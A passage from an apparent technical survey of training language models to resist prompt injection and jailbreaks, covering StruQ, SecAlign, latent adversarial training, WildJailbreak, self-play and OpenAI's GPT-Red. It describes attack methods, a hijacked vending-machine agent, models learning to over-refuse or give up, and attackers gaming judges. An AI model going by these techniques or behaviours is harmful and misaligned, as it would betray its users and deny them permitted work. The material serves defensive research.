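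Processor time adds to the cost of queries. Padmakumar and colleagues used 16 high-end processors for about 15 hours per pass over their data, or roughly 720 processor-hours for three passes. Yin, Jin and colleagues could not afford to train against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family. Near-copies raise the cost of each useful attack, because ten rewordings of one attack add little to a training set.

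An attacker model should normally finish its training against the model that the developer wants to protect, since attacks that fail on that model are of little use for training it. If the attacker never succeeds against that model, it can first train against the developer's older models. A trained attacker can also be a good starting point for the next one. Further training an attacker against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 raised the share of scenarios it broke in ten tries from 35.5% to 82.3%, and the resulting attacker still broke 73.9% on version 1.3.

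A lenient judge helps training by making successes more common, but some of those successes will be false. For most of its tests, PISmith used a language model as the judge, and it accepted any response that followed the main intent of the planted instruction. On AgentDojo, where a program checks that the agent took the right action with the right details, the ASR per attempt against GPT-5-nano was 24%, compared with 95% on a simpler, single-step benchmark.

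A strict judge can still be unreliable. Some of the fixed detectors used by Padmakumar and colleagues missed harmful code in programming languages they did not cover. In early trials, an attacker model trained directly on a single detector tended to learn simple ways to trigger it. Varied rubrics largely avoided this problem. A reasonable compromise is to train with a judge that counts enough attacks as successes, then recheck the stored attacks with a stricter one, as Gray Swan did with its contest entries.

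### Keeping the attacker model secure

A leaked or stolen attacker model is more dangerous than a leaked or stolen list of attacks, because the model can write new attacks for targets its developer never considered. It may also be easy to copy and run. The one that broke Terra has 4 billion parameters, few enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

Developers can protect an attacker model's weights like other security secrets by limiting access to a few named people, logging every use, and keeping the training environment disconnected from real services. The stored attacks need similar protection. They should also stay out of general training data, where they could contaminate later tests or teach an ordinary model to write attacks.

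Research teams differ in what they publish. Padmakumar and colleagues withhold their attack data apart from a few illustrations, and OpenAI has released neither its attacker model, GPT-Red, nor the full training recipe. The PISmith and *Climbing the Hill* teams have published their code so that others can test defences with it. Keeping one attacker model secret therefore gives limited protection, because an outsider with a modest budget can train another. The outsider would still have to send thousands of attacks to the target, which a provider monitoring for them could notice.

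## Training a language model on known attacks

A developer with a stored set of attacks can train the defender model to behave correctly on them. In the simplest approach, the set stays fixed throughout training. The three common ways to train on it differ in what the developer has to store with each attack. The table illustrates them with one attacked inbox from the email assistant, in which a stranger's message tries to make the assistant forward the password-reset code.

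| Method | Stored with the attacked inbox | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A correct response, with the summary and calendar entries | Makes the correct response more likely |
| Preference optimisation | The correct response and a hijacked one, which forwards the code | Makes the correct response more likely relative to the hijacked one |
| Reinforcement learning | A program that checks the mailbox and calendar | Makes runs more likely if they finish the user's task and ignore the planted one |

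### Supervised fine-tuning

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) used supervised fine-tuning to defend two small open-weight models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, against prompt injection. They first changed the input format so that a program puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted data in separate sections, divided by reserved tokens. The program deletes any copy of those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge the divider, but the model still has to learn what the divider means.

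To teach it, they altered an ordinary collection of instructions and answers:

- Half the examples stayed as they were, to preserve utility.
- A quarter had an instruction from another example added to the data.
- A quarter had a fake answer added first and then the extra instruction, as if the original task were over.

The correct response always answers only the original instruction. (Examples without a data section also stayed unchanged, so fewer than half contained an attack.)

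The researchers then planted a command in each of 208 test inputs. Before training, the best handwritten attack worked on 96% of them. Afterwards, no handwritten attack worked on more than 2%, and the quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. Automated attacks were more successful against the trained models. TAP, the search method described earlier, worked on 9% of inputs with Llama and 36% with Mistral. GCG, which uses the model's gradients to choose a string of tokens to add to the planted text, worked on 58% with Llama and 56% with Mistral.

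One likely reason is that the training examples used planted instructions chosen at random from unrelated tasks. But about two-thirds of TAP's attacks on the trained models connected the planted instruction to the user's request.

### Preference optimisation

The training objective may be another reason. For an input $x$ and a correct response $y_w$, supervised fine-tuning minimises $-\log p(y_w\mid x)$, which makes the correct response more likely but doesn't directly penalise the hijacked one, $y_l$. Raising the probability of one class in a ten-class classifier has to lower the others, but a language model has so many possible responses that making $y_w$ more likely may barely affect the probability of $y_l$.

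Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore trained on both responses, using a standard method called direct preference optimisation. The loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to input $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model made before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the team set the constant $\beta$ to 0.1.

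The two models are identical at the start, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training leaves the probability of the correct summary unchanged but divides the probability of the response that forwards the code by $e^{20}$, the difference inside the brackets becomes $0.1\times20=2$ and the loss falls to 0.13.

The loss would also be 0.13 if the correct summary had become $e^{10}$ times less likely and the hijacked response $e^{30}$ times less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. A developer should therefore check separately that correct responses haven't become less likely. SecAlign lowered the average log-probability of hijacked responses to about −300, compared with −140 for StruQ, without affecting that of correct responses.

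Nobody has to write attacks or label answers to make the data, because the planted instruction comes from another example in the collection and that example's stored answer serves as the hijacked response. With SecAlign, the strongest automated attacks worked on 1% of inputs for one model and 8% for another, compared with 27% and 45% with StruQ. More data improved both methods, but SecAlign had a lower attack success rate with a fifth of the examples than StruQ had with all of them.

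### A shortcut in the training examples

SecAlign seemed to preserve utility in tests that each gave a small model a single trusted instruction. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested the trained model as an agent. With no attack present, the model completed 6.2% of AgentDojo tasks, down from 59.8% before the training.

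SecAlign always put the planted instructions at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the developer's standing instructions come first and the user's request comes last, so the model ignored the user. When one user asked it to read a notice from a landlord and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty answer.

Meta-SecAlign makes two changes. It puts the planted instruction at the start of the data in 45% of examples and at the end in another 45%, while the remaining 10% use a fake answer. It also replaces the stored answers, which came from an old OpenAI model, with the defender's own. Before training, the defender produces the correct response by answering the clean input, and the hijacked response by answering only the planted instruction. The defender doesn't need to be secure, because it never receives the clean input and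 the planted instruction together.

The table compares versions of the 70-billion-parameter model. WASP tests web navigation, and SEP is a set of about 9,100 inputs, each with a different planted task. Each ASR is the share of test cases in which a prewritten attack worked.

| Training | AgentDojo utility | WASP utility | AgentDojo ASR | SEP ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 62.2% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
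| SecAlign | 6.2% | 45.9% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Own answers, attack at the end | 15.5% | 48.6% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Old answers, varied position | 15.5% | 48.6% | 0% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5's answers, varied position | 57.7% | 59.5% | 7.7% | 36.2% |
| Own answers, varied position (Meta-SecAlign) | 84.5% | 59.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |

Neither change was enough on its own. Training on answers from GPT-5, a much stronger model, gave worse security than training on the defender's own answers, probably because the defender spent part of its training learning to imitate GPT-5's style. The three versions with an AgentDojo ASR of zero were the ones that could hardly do the tasks, so choosing by ASR alone would have selected the least useful models.

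The rise in utility from 59.8% to 84.5% is specific to this Llama model, which often failed to produce a working tool call before training. With Qwen3.6-27B, a newer open-weight model, utility fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%, and the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 26.7% to 2.2%. The method changes only a small set of added weights, and a developer can scale their effect up or down afterwards to trade security against utility without further training.

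Attackers who adapt are still a problem. GCG succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter version on 47.1% of inputs, and trained attacker models have since broken the 8-billion-parameter version almost every time.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains the assistant on its own attempts rather than on responses written in advance. The assistant works through the attacked inbox, and a program checks whether it finished the user's task and whether it carried out the planted one. Training then makes successful runs more likely, often through GRPO, which developers also use to train attacker models. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues think models that reason at length before answering will need this kind of training. Their method trains on fixed answers, and they tested Qwen3.6-27B only with its reasoning switched off.

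A poorly chosen reward can train the assistant to stop working. Suppose that in ten runs it finishes the user's task and ignores the planted text four times, and fails the task and obeys the planted text six times. If finishing the task and not obeying the planted text are worth half a point each, these runs average 0.4 points. An assistant that stops at the first message never obeys the planted text, so it scores 0.5 every time, and training pushes it towards stopping. If the assistant instead scores one point only when it finishes the task and ignores the planted text, working still averages 0.4 but stopping scores zero.

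Even with the better reward, a single score covers the whole run. If the assistant writes a good summary, enters two meetings in the calendar and then forwards the code, every step gets the same zero. He et al. point out that such a score can't identify which tokens caused the failure, and argue that agents can therefore learn to refuse or give up whenever the data looks suspicious. Their method adds a separate training signal for each token, to discourage forwarding the code without discouraging the other steps.

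### Attacking the activations

Developers can also train against attacks that no one has written as text. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers for every token, called activations, to the next. In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes these numbers directly. If $f_\theta$ stands for the earlier layers and $g_\theta$ for the later ones, the objective is

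$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

This is the min-max objective from image classification, with the change $\delta$ applied inside the model and its size limited to $\varepsilon$. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) applies the change earlier in the model, to the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens.

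Attacks on activations take little compute because activations, unlike words, can change by any small amount, so projected gradient descent can find an attack in a few passes through the model. GCG has to search through tokens, which took over 30 minutes per example in Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues' tests. They estimated that running it throughout training would take thousands of processor-hours, even on a small dataset. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) reported that training against activation attacks made a model more resistant to jailbreaks than training on GCG attacks did, with orders of magnitude less compute.

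However, the limit $\varepsilon$ on changes to the activations has no clear connection to what an attacker can write. Some of the allowed changes may match no possible text, so some of the training may be wasted on attacks that can't happen. Other attacks, such as a complete rewrite or a long conversation, may change the activations by far more than $\varepsilon$.

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had people attack several defended models, including one with latent adversarial training, over many turns. They reported success rates above 70% against defences that had kept the success rates of automated single-turn attacks in single digits.

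### WildJailbreak and the amount of data

WildJailbreak, introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024), was an early attempt to build a large and varied training set of jailbreaks. The team started from public logs of people talking to chatbots and used a language model to identify the tactics in each jailbreak attempt, such as inventing a fictional setting. This produced about 105,000 tactics, which they grouped into 5,700 clusters. To make new attacks, they had a language model rewrite plain harmful requests using a few of the tactics for each. They then discarded rewrites that were off the subject or no longer harmful.

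The finished set had about 262,000 examples of four kinds:

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Worded like a jailbreak | 82,728 | 78,706 |

Nearly half the set consists of harmless requests. Some are plain requests worded like harmful ones, and the rest use the style of a jailbreak to ask for something innocent. Without these examples, a model could score well by refusing anything that mentions a dangerous subject or sets up a role-play.

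The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 150,000 general examples plus varying amounts of WildJailbreak data. Adding just 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made the model much safer, but bringing attack success below 5% took up to 60,000. The number probably depends on the model, since *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models need fewer attacked examples but more compute.

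WildJailbreak can't simply be reused for the email assistant, because it teaches a model when to refuse its user.

### Training on conflicts between instructions

Later datasets train models to choose between instructions from different sources. Under an instruction hierarchy, each source has a rank, and when two instructions conflict, the model follows the one from the higher-ranked source. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, OpenAI's first version, in 2024, had three ranks and used language models as judges. Its 2026 dataset, IH-Challenge, has four ranks (from highest to lowest, system, developer, user and tools) and replaces the judges with short Python programs.

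*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) explains why such data is hard to design. If a model breaks a rule during a difficult task, it may have followed the wrong instruction or followed the right one badly. Models can also learn to refuse too often.

The team used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on the dataset, and generated more attacks during training. OpenAI reports that average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1% and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little loss of ability. The model also reached the top of an internal prompt-injection test, but this is weaker evidence because the test uses only static attacks.

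Programs can write the answers as well as check them. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), each example contains two instructions for processing a text, such as putting a sentence in capitals and putting it in lower case, and one instruction outranks the other. A program carries out each instruction. The result for the higher-ranked instruction is the correct response for preference optimisation, and the other result is the incorrect one. This avoids labelling errors by a judge, but the method only covers tasks a program can carry out.

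### Gemini 2.5

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacked Gemini 2.0 and used the results to train Gemini 2.5, a commercial model. In the paper's tests, the attacker wants private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number, and can write only in an email or a calendar entry.

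TAP, actor-critic and beam search were used to find planted text that the target model would obey. In actor-critic, one model suggests text and another criticises it, guided by the estimated probability that the target will obey. Beam search adds random tokens to the text and keeps those that raise this probability. Finding a successful attack on the small Flash version of Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

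The team built the training data in three steps:

1. They generated varied conversations with different tools, subjects and private details.
2. They gave the successful attacks to a language model as examples, and it wrote many thousands more.
3. They had Gemini respond to the attacked conversations with a warning in its prompt, and kept the responses that did the user's task and ignored the attack.

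Like Meta-SecAlign, this method trains the model on responses in a style close to its own. Google used these responses for supervised fine-tuning and added reinforcement learning, which doesn't require them.

The next table gives the results for passport numbers. Each ASR is the share of new conversations in which the best single attack worked. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

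| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Google summarises this as an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average fall in percentage points. Most of the fall comes from beam search, whose random tokens look nothing like ordinary writing. The average fall for the two attacks written in natural language was about 29 points. TAP remained almost as effective on the tool missing from the training data.

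The two Gemini models differ in other ways besides this training, so the table doesn't isolate its effect. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it easier to attack in natural language, which would hide some of the training's benefit.

A static test alone would have made the model look much more robust. The team replayed attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 in 1,799 prompts that used tools absent from the training data, and ASR fell from 92% to 18%. The attacks in the table, which were developed against each model separately, succeeded far more often.

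A warning not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text, reduced TAP's success rate on the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had already limited TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this case came from the warning. The warning would also hinder a user who wanted to share such information.

Google reports that the training caused no noticeable loss of ability in Gemini. It cites the model's score of 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, which put it level with other leading models at the time. Gemini was therefore still competitive after the training, but measuring any loss of ability would require a comparison with the same model trained without the attacks.

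The published results cover a single round of training, although Google continually runs its attacks against new versions. Contest attacks now rarely work on recent Gemini models, which suggests that training on known attacks has become better at stopping them.

### One batch for the email assistant

A batch is the group of examples that a model processes before each update to its weights. For the email assistant, a batch of 20 inboxes might contain:

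- Eight attacked inboxes. The planted text varies in position, style and goal, and the correct response completes the summary and calendar entries without carrying it out.
- Eight clean inboxes with no commands in them. The correct response is an ordinary summary with any meetings entered.
- Four harmless inboxes that contain commands. In three, a colleague asks for some figures by Friday, and the assistant should report the request without sending anything. In the fourth, the user has told the assistant to do what the colleague asks, so it should send them.

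For preference optimisation, three of the four attacked inboxes give two pairs of responses each. These inboxes contain a request that the assistant should report, and it can go wrong either by sending the figures or by leaving the request out of the summary. The fourth inbox gives one pair, in which the wrong response ignores the request. Clean inboxes have no hijacked response, so the developer can use supervised fine-tuning for them.

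If one kind is missing, the model can satisfy the rest of the batch with a bad rule:

| Left out | Rule that fits the remaining examples | Resulting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked inboxes | Ignore plain requests in emails, but believe text that imitates the developer or claims the task is finished | The assistant forwards the code |
| Clean inboxes | Assume that every inbox contains something to ignore | Ordinary details and meetings go missing |
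| Harmless inboxes with commands | Treat every command in an email as an attack | The summary omits the colleague's request, and the assistant won't send the figures even when the user wants it to |

The first row has the strongest evidence. Before StruQ's training, attacks that used a fake answer followed by a new instruction worked on 96% of inputs.

The evidence for the second row is mixed. SecAlign trained only on attacked inputs and produced an agent that ignored its user. Meta-SecAlign also trained only on attacked inputs but kept nearly all of the model's utility, so adding clean examples is not the only remedy. It is still a sensible precaution, because the developer may not know which shortcut the attacked examples contain.

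The third row is partly a prediction. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that the correct responses in their data, as in the data for earlier defences, ignore the planted instruction instead of treating it as part of the text. Training on such data could have made the models worse at handling harmless commands, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama model improved on a test of rewriting commands without obeying them, from 19.8% correct before Meta-SecAlign's training to 78.9% afterwards.

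When summarizing, though, a model can leave out a sentence that it would have to use in a rewriting task. Neither attack success rate (ASR) nor utility on inboxes without commands can reveal that failure. To find it, the developer has to check whether summaries of harmless mail include the requests that people actually made.

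## Training attacker and defender together

A fixed attack set becomes less useful as the defender model learns. Once the email assistant resists every stored message, further training on those messages changes little, but a stranger can still write one unlike any of them. The developer could train a new attacker model against the improved assistant, collect the attacks that succeed, train the assistant on them and start again. Self-play combines these steps by training an attacker model and one or more defender models at the same time, with each adapting to the other's latest version.

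### The rewards on each side

The simplest arrangement is a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. This suits a rule that is either kept or broken. For example, if the defender must never reveal a PIN, a program can check whether the PIN appears in the answer and give the point to the attacker if it does, or to the defender if it doesn't.

An agent working on a task has more possible outcomes. Suppose the email assistant scores a point only if it finishes the summary and ignores the planted text. The table compares two ways of rewarding the attacker.

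| Outcome | Assistant's reward | Attacker's reward, zero-sum | Attacker's reward for its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the summary, keeps the code | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Stops at the first message | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forwards the code | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the zero-sum version, the attacker gets the same reward for making the assistant stop as for stealing the code. Stopping it is probably easier, so the attacker may learn to write confusing messages instead of persuasive ones, which would give the assistant little practice at resisting theft.

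Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, make a similar objection about jailbreaks. If the attacker is rewarded for every bad answer, it can win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which neither helps nor properly refuses. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker instead tries to get a helpful answer to a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one.

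### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Zero-sum games are still attractive because they come with a guarantee. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, prove it for an idealised version of Self-RedTeam, their method in which one model plays both roles. The attacker writes a prompt $x$ and the defender gives a response $y$. A judge then gives a reward $r$, which is −1 for an unsafe response and zero or more for a safe one. The game is

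$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the policies of the attacker and defender, meaning the probabilities with which they produce each text.

At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. Liu and colleagues prove that the defender's response is then safe for every prompt, including prompts nobody has tried:

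1. Suppose that some prompt still gets an unsafe response.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time and bring the average reward down to −1. At equilibrium it is already doing as well as it can, so the average must be −1 there too.
3. A defender that refused everything would score at least zero, because a refusal is safe.
4. The defender could therefore do better by switching, which contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium.

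"Safe" here means safe according to the judge, so any mistakes by the judge remain. The proof also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt. It covers only the pure zero-sum reward, whereas Self-RedTeam adds rewards for using the right format and for preserving the meaning of the original request.

Liu and colleagues treat these additions as constraints on each side and argue that the guarantee still holds. But one of their constraints forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, which rules out the defender in step 3 that refuses everything. The proof then needs another defender that is always safe and obeys the constraints. Such a defender may well exist, but they don't show that it does.

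Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee training will reach an equilibrium. A trained attacker tries only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and if it never finds the ones that still work, both sides can stop improving while the defender remains unsafe.

The attacker and defender can also cycle through the same strategies without making lasting progress. Suppose the attacker imitates the developer's instructions until the assistant learns to ignore such messages, then switches to imitating the assistant's own reasoning. While the assistant learns to resist the second attack, it may lose some of its resistance to the first, and the attacker can go back to imitating the developer.

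### Self-RedTeam's measured gain

Self-RedTeam starts with 26,000 plainly worded requests from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful and half harmless. The model acts as the attacker and rewrites half of each kind, disguising harmful requests and making harmless ones look suspicious. It then answers as the defender, without seeing the attacker's reasoning, and a separate classifier judges the result. The attacker also scores when the defender refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

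The table gives results for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. "Defender only" means reinforcement learning on a fixed set of requests. Each ASR is the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, and the win rate compares the quality of ordinary answers with those of a reference model.

| Training | WildJailbreak ASR | WildGuardTest ASR | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Win rate |
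|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 16.9% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 9.4% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 5.4% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, plus general examples | 50.5% | 12.2% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus general examples | 37.2% | 8.0% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

Self-play gave lower attack success rates than defender-only training, with or without the general examples. Adding the examples restored the quality of ordinary answers but reduced the safety gain. But on DAN, a set of role-play jailbreaks, both methods had attack success rates of about 10% when trained with the general examples.

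Self-play also made the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used one tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

The comparison of defenders probably overstates the benefit of self-play, because the defender-only model seems to have trained only on plainly worded requests. A fairer baseline is a defender trained against an attacker model that writes jailbreaks but doesn't improve. Paulus and colleagues tested this with AdvGame on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also tested two other features of their method: a judge that compares pairs of responses, and a running average of recent weights that generates the training text.

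| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores one response at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker helped, but the judge and the averaging made more difference. A developer who adopts self-play but gets the judge or the averaging wrong could easily do worse than one who uses a fixed attacker and a good judge.

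Paulus and colleagues also object to using one model for both roles, because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is itself unsafe, so they used two separate models. In their tests on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the search method TAP succeeded on 48.8% of harmful requests before either kind of training, 40.3% after Self-RedTeam and 10.0% after AdvGame. Against GCG, which uses gradients, the two trained models were about equal, at 23.4% and 25.3%.

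Separate models don't fully explain AdvGame's lead. A version with separate models and a training algorithm closer to Self-RedTeam's had an ASR of 22.3% on WildJailbreak, about midway between Self-RedTeam's 41.1% and the full method's 8.5%.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker model, applies self-play on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) built its training scenarios from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models, such as web research, email, calendars and coding. The attacker's goals include stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting files. Some attacks are images, such as a coffee receipt with a planted web address.

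The threat model for these scenarios lets GPT-Red change one tool response or a few unimportant files. It could rewrite one email or search result, for example, but not the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at the place where its attack will go. A round of training then works roughly as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender, an attacker goal and a place for the attack.
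2. GPT-Red drafts attacks and tries them on the defender, within a limited number of queries. Sometimes it sees the defender's whole run and even the probabilities of its tokens, which few real attackers could obtain.
3. GPT-Red submits one attack. Programs and language models check that it obeys the threat model, and an invalid attack earns nothing.
4. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place.
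5. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the user's task. Training updates both models.

The attacker's and defender's rewards are often opposites in direct-injection scenarios, where a user or developer message is meant to override a higher-ranked instruction, but they typically are not for agents.

In early trials against a single defender, GPT-Red often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) warn in *AUTOPI* that a repetitive attacker teaches a defender to recognise only one pattern. Wallace and colleagues therefore used a population of defenders with different strengths, so that GPT-Red had to look for each one's weaknesses. To check the effect, they trained an early version against nine frozen defenders and replayed each successful attack on the other eight. The replayed attacks often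 failed, which suggests that GPT-Red had tailored them to particular defenders.

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for recent GPT-5 models, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety run of its kind.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), says that the company first trained GPT-Red through self-play and then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 was therefore not one of the defenders in the self-play.

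### GPT-Red as an attacker

In the trial on a replica of the IPI Arena, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The target was GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red had not trained on the scenarios. But much of GPT-Red's lead may come from being able to test attacks before submitting one. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human figure when it wrote a single untested attack. It did much better when it could query the defender, though not as well as GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never try.

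GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and cancel another customer's order. The successful message contained fabricated data that made it seem to come from a trusted administrator.

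### The results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI reports that the model failed one-sixth as often on the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark as its best production model from four months earlier. The next table gives OpenAI's other main results for GPT-5.6.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections in held-out environments | 0.05% |
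| GPT-Red on the IPI Arena replica | under 4% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% (94.8% on GPT-5.1) |
| Held-out indirect attacks, datasets and kinds of task | 11% to just under 50% |
| Attacks people wrote for the IPI Arena, replayed | 0% |

The range is wide partly because the tests select attacks differently. The 0.05% is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including weak ones. An attacker with thousands of tries could still expect some successes. For one held-out test, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They note that ambiguous scenarios and grading errors make a perfect score impossible on some tests.

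All these figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat most of the tests because GPT-Red is internal. Most of the figures also measure resistance to GPT-Red, the attacker that supplied the training data. That is weaker evidence of robustness than resistance to a new attacker, because GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise patterns peculiar to GPT-Red's attacks.

OpenAI's checks on unseen scenarios address part of this problem. When the team trained GPT-5.6, it held back all the agentic coding tasks and one dataset from each broad kind of task. Results on these tasks show that the model's resistance carries over to new tasks, but they don't show whether it carries over to a new attacker. The replayed human attacks come from people rather than the attacker used in training, but they were written for earlier models and don't adapt to GPT-5.6.

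Tests with other attacks gave worse results. In second-hand figures from Gray Swan's later set, a fifth of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts. The small attacker models that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained in stages also broke Luna and Terra in many scenarios. Those are different models from Sol, so the results are only indirect evidence about it. Still, I would not read 0.05% as an estimate of how often a determined outsider would succeed.

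OpenAI also reports that the training didn't affect the model's general abilities. It says it tested for over-refusal and concludes that GPT-5.6 didn't become robust by refusing legitimate requests. But neither the announcement nor the paper includes the over-refusal scores, so readers can't check that conclusion.

### When joint training is worth its cost

In Self-RedTeam, self-play took 44% to 48% longer than defender-only training, because the model also had to write the attacks. For a developer who already has a good attack set, a frozen attacker model that can query the current defender is a sensible intermediate step. Wallace and colleagues compared the two approaches on direct injections and found that self-play produced the more robust defender. Paulus and colleagues found a smaller benefit on some tests. Joint training seems worthwhile when a frozen attacker has stopped finding useful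 attacks but newly trained attackers still break the defender.

Joint training also needs a judge that is hard to exploit. OpenAI's attacker models often won by finding ambiguities in the rules. In one scenario, the defender was told not to use Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the checking program counted the answer as a violation. More training on such a scenario improves the attacker's score without exposing a real weakness.

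Developers can detect cycling by saving copies of both models during training and testing every attacker against every defender. If the latest defender resists the latest attacker but fails against a much earlier one, it has forgotten an earlier defense. Wallace and colleagues ran this kind of test and found that later attackers were almost always better against all the saved defenders, so the attacker, at least, was not just cycling between tactics. Keeping older opponents in the training population makes forgetting less likely.

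A weak attacker is harder to notice because its success rate can be misleading. In *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76% over three rounds of joint training, while the average rating for how convincing its successful attacks were fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. The improvement per round also shrank from 23 to 10 percentage points. The paper treats this as a sign that the game was converging, but the same numbers would appear if the attacker had stopped finding good attacks. Testing the defender against a separately trained attacker would help distinguish between these explanations. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes training the attacker alone first, so that it isn't weak when joint training begins.

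The same paper mixes harmless requests into each of the defender's batches, but refusals can still rise. Liu and colleagues also included harmless requests, but when they removed the hidden reasoning from their method, a Llama model answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 93.6% with the reasoning. After AdvGame training, a Llama model's score on such requests fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while its score on XSTest, another test of over-refusal, rose from 84.4% to 88.0%, so a developer who checked only XSTest would have missed the problem.

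## Why a larger attack set can train a weaker model

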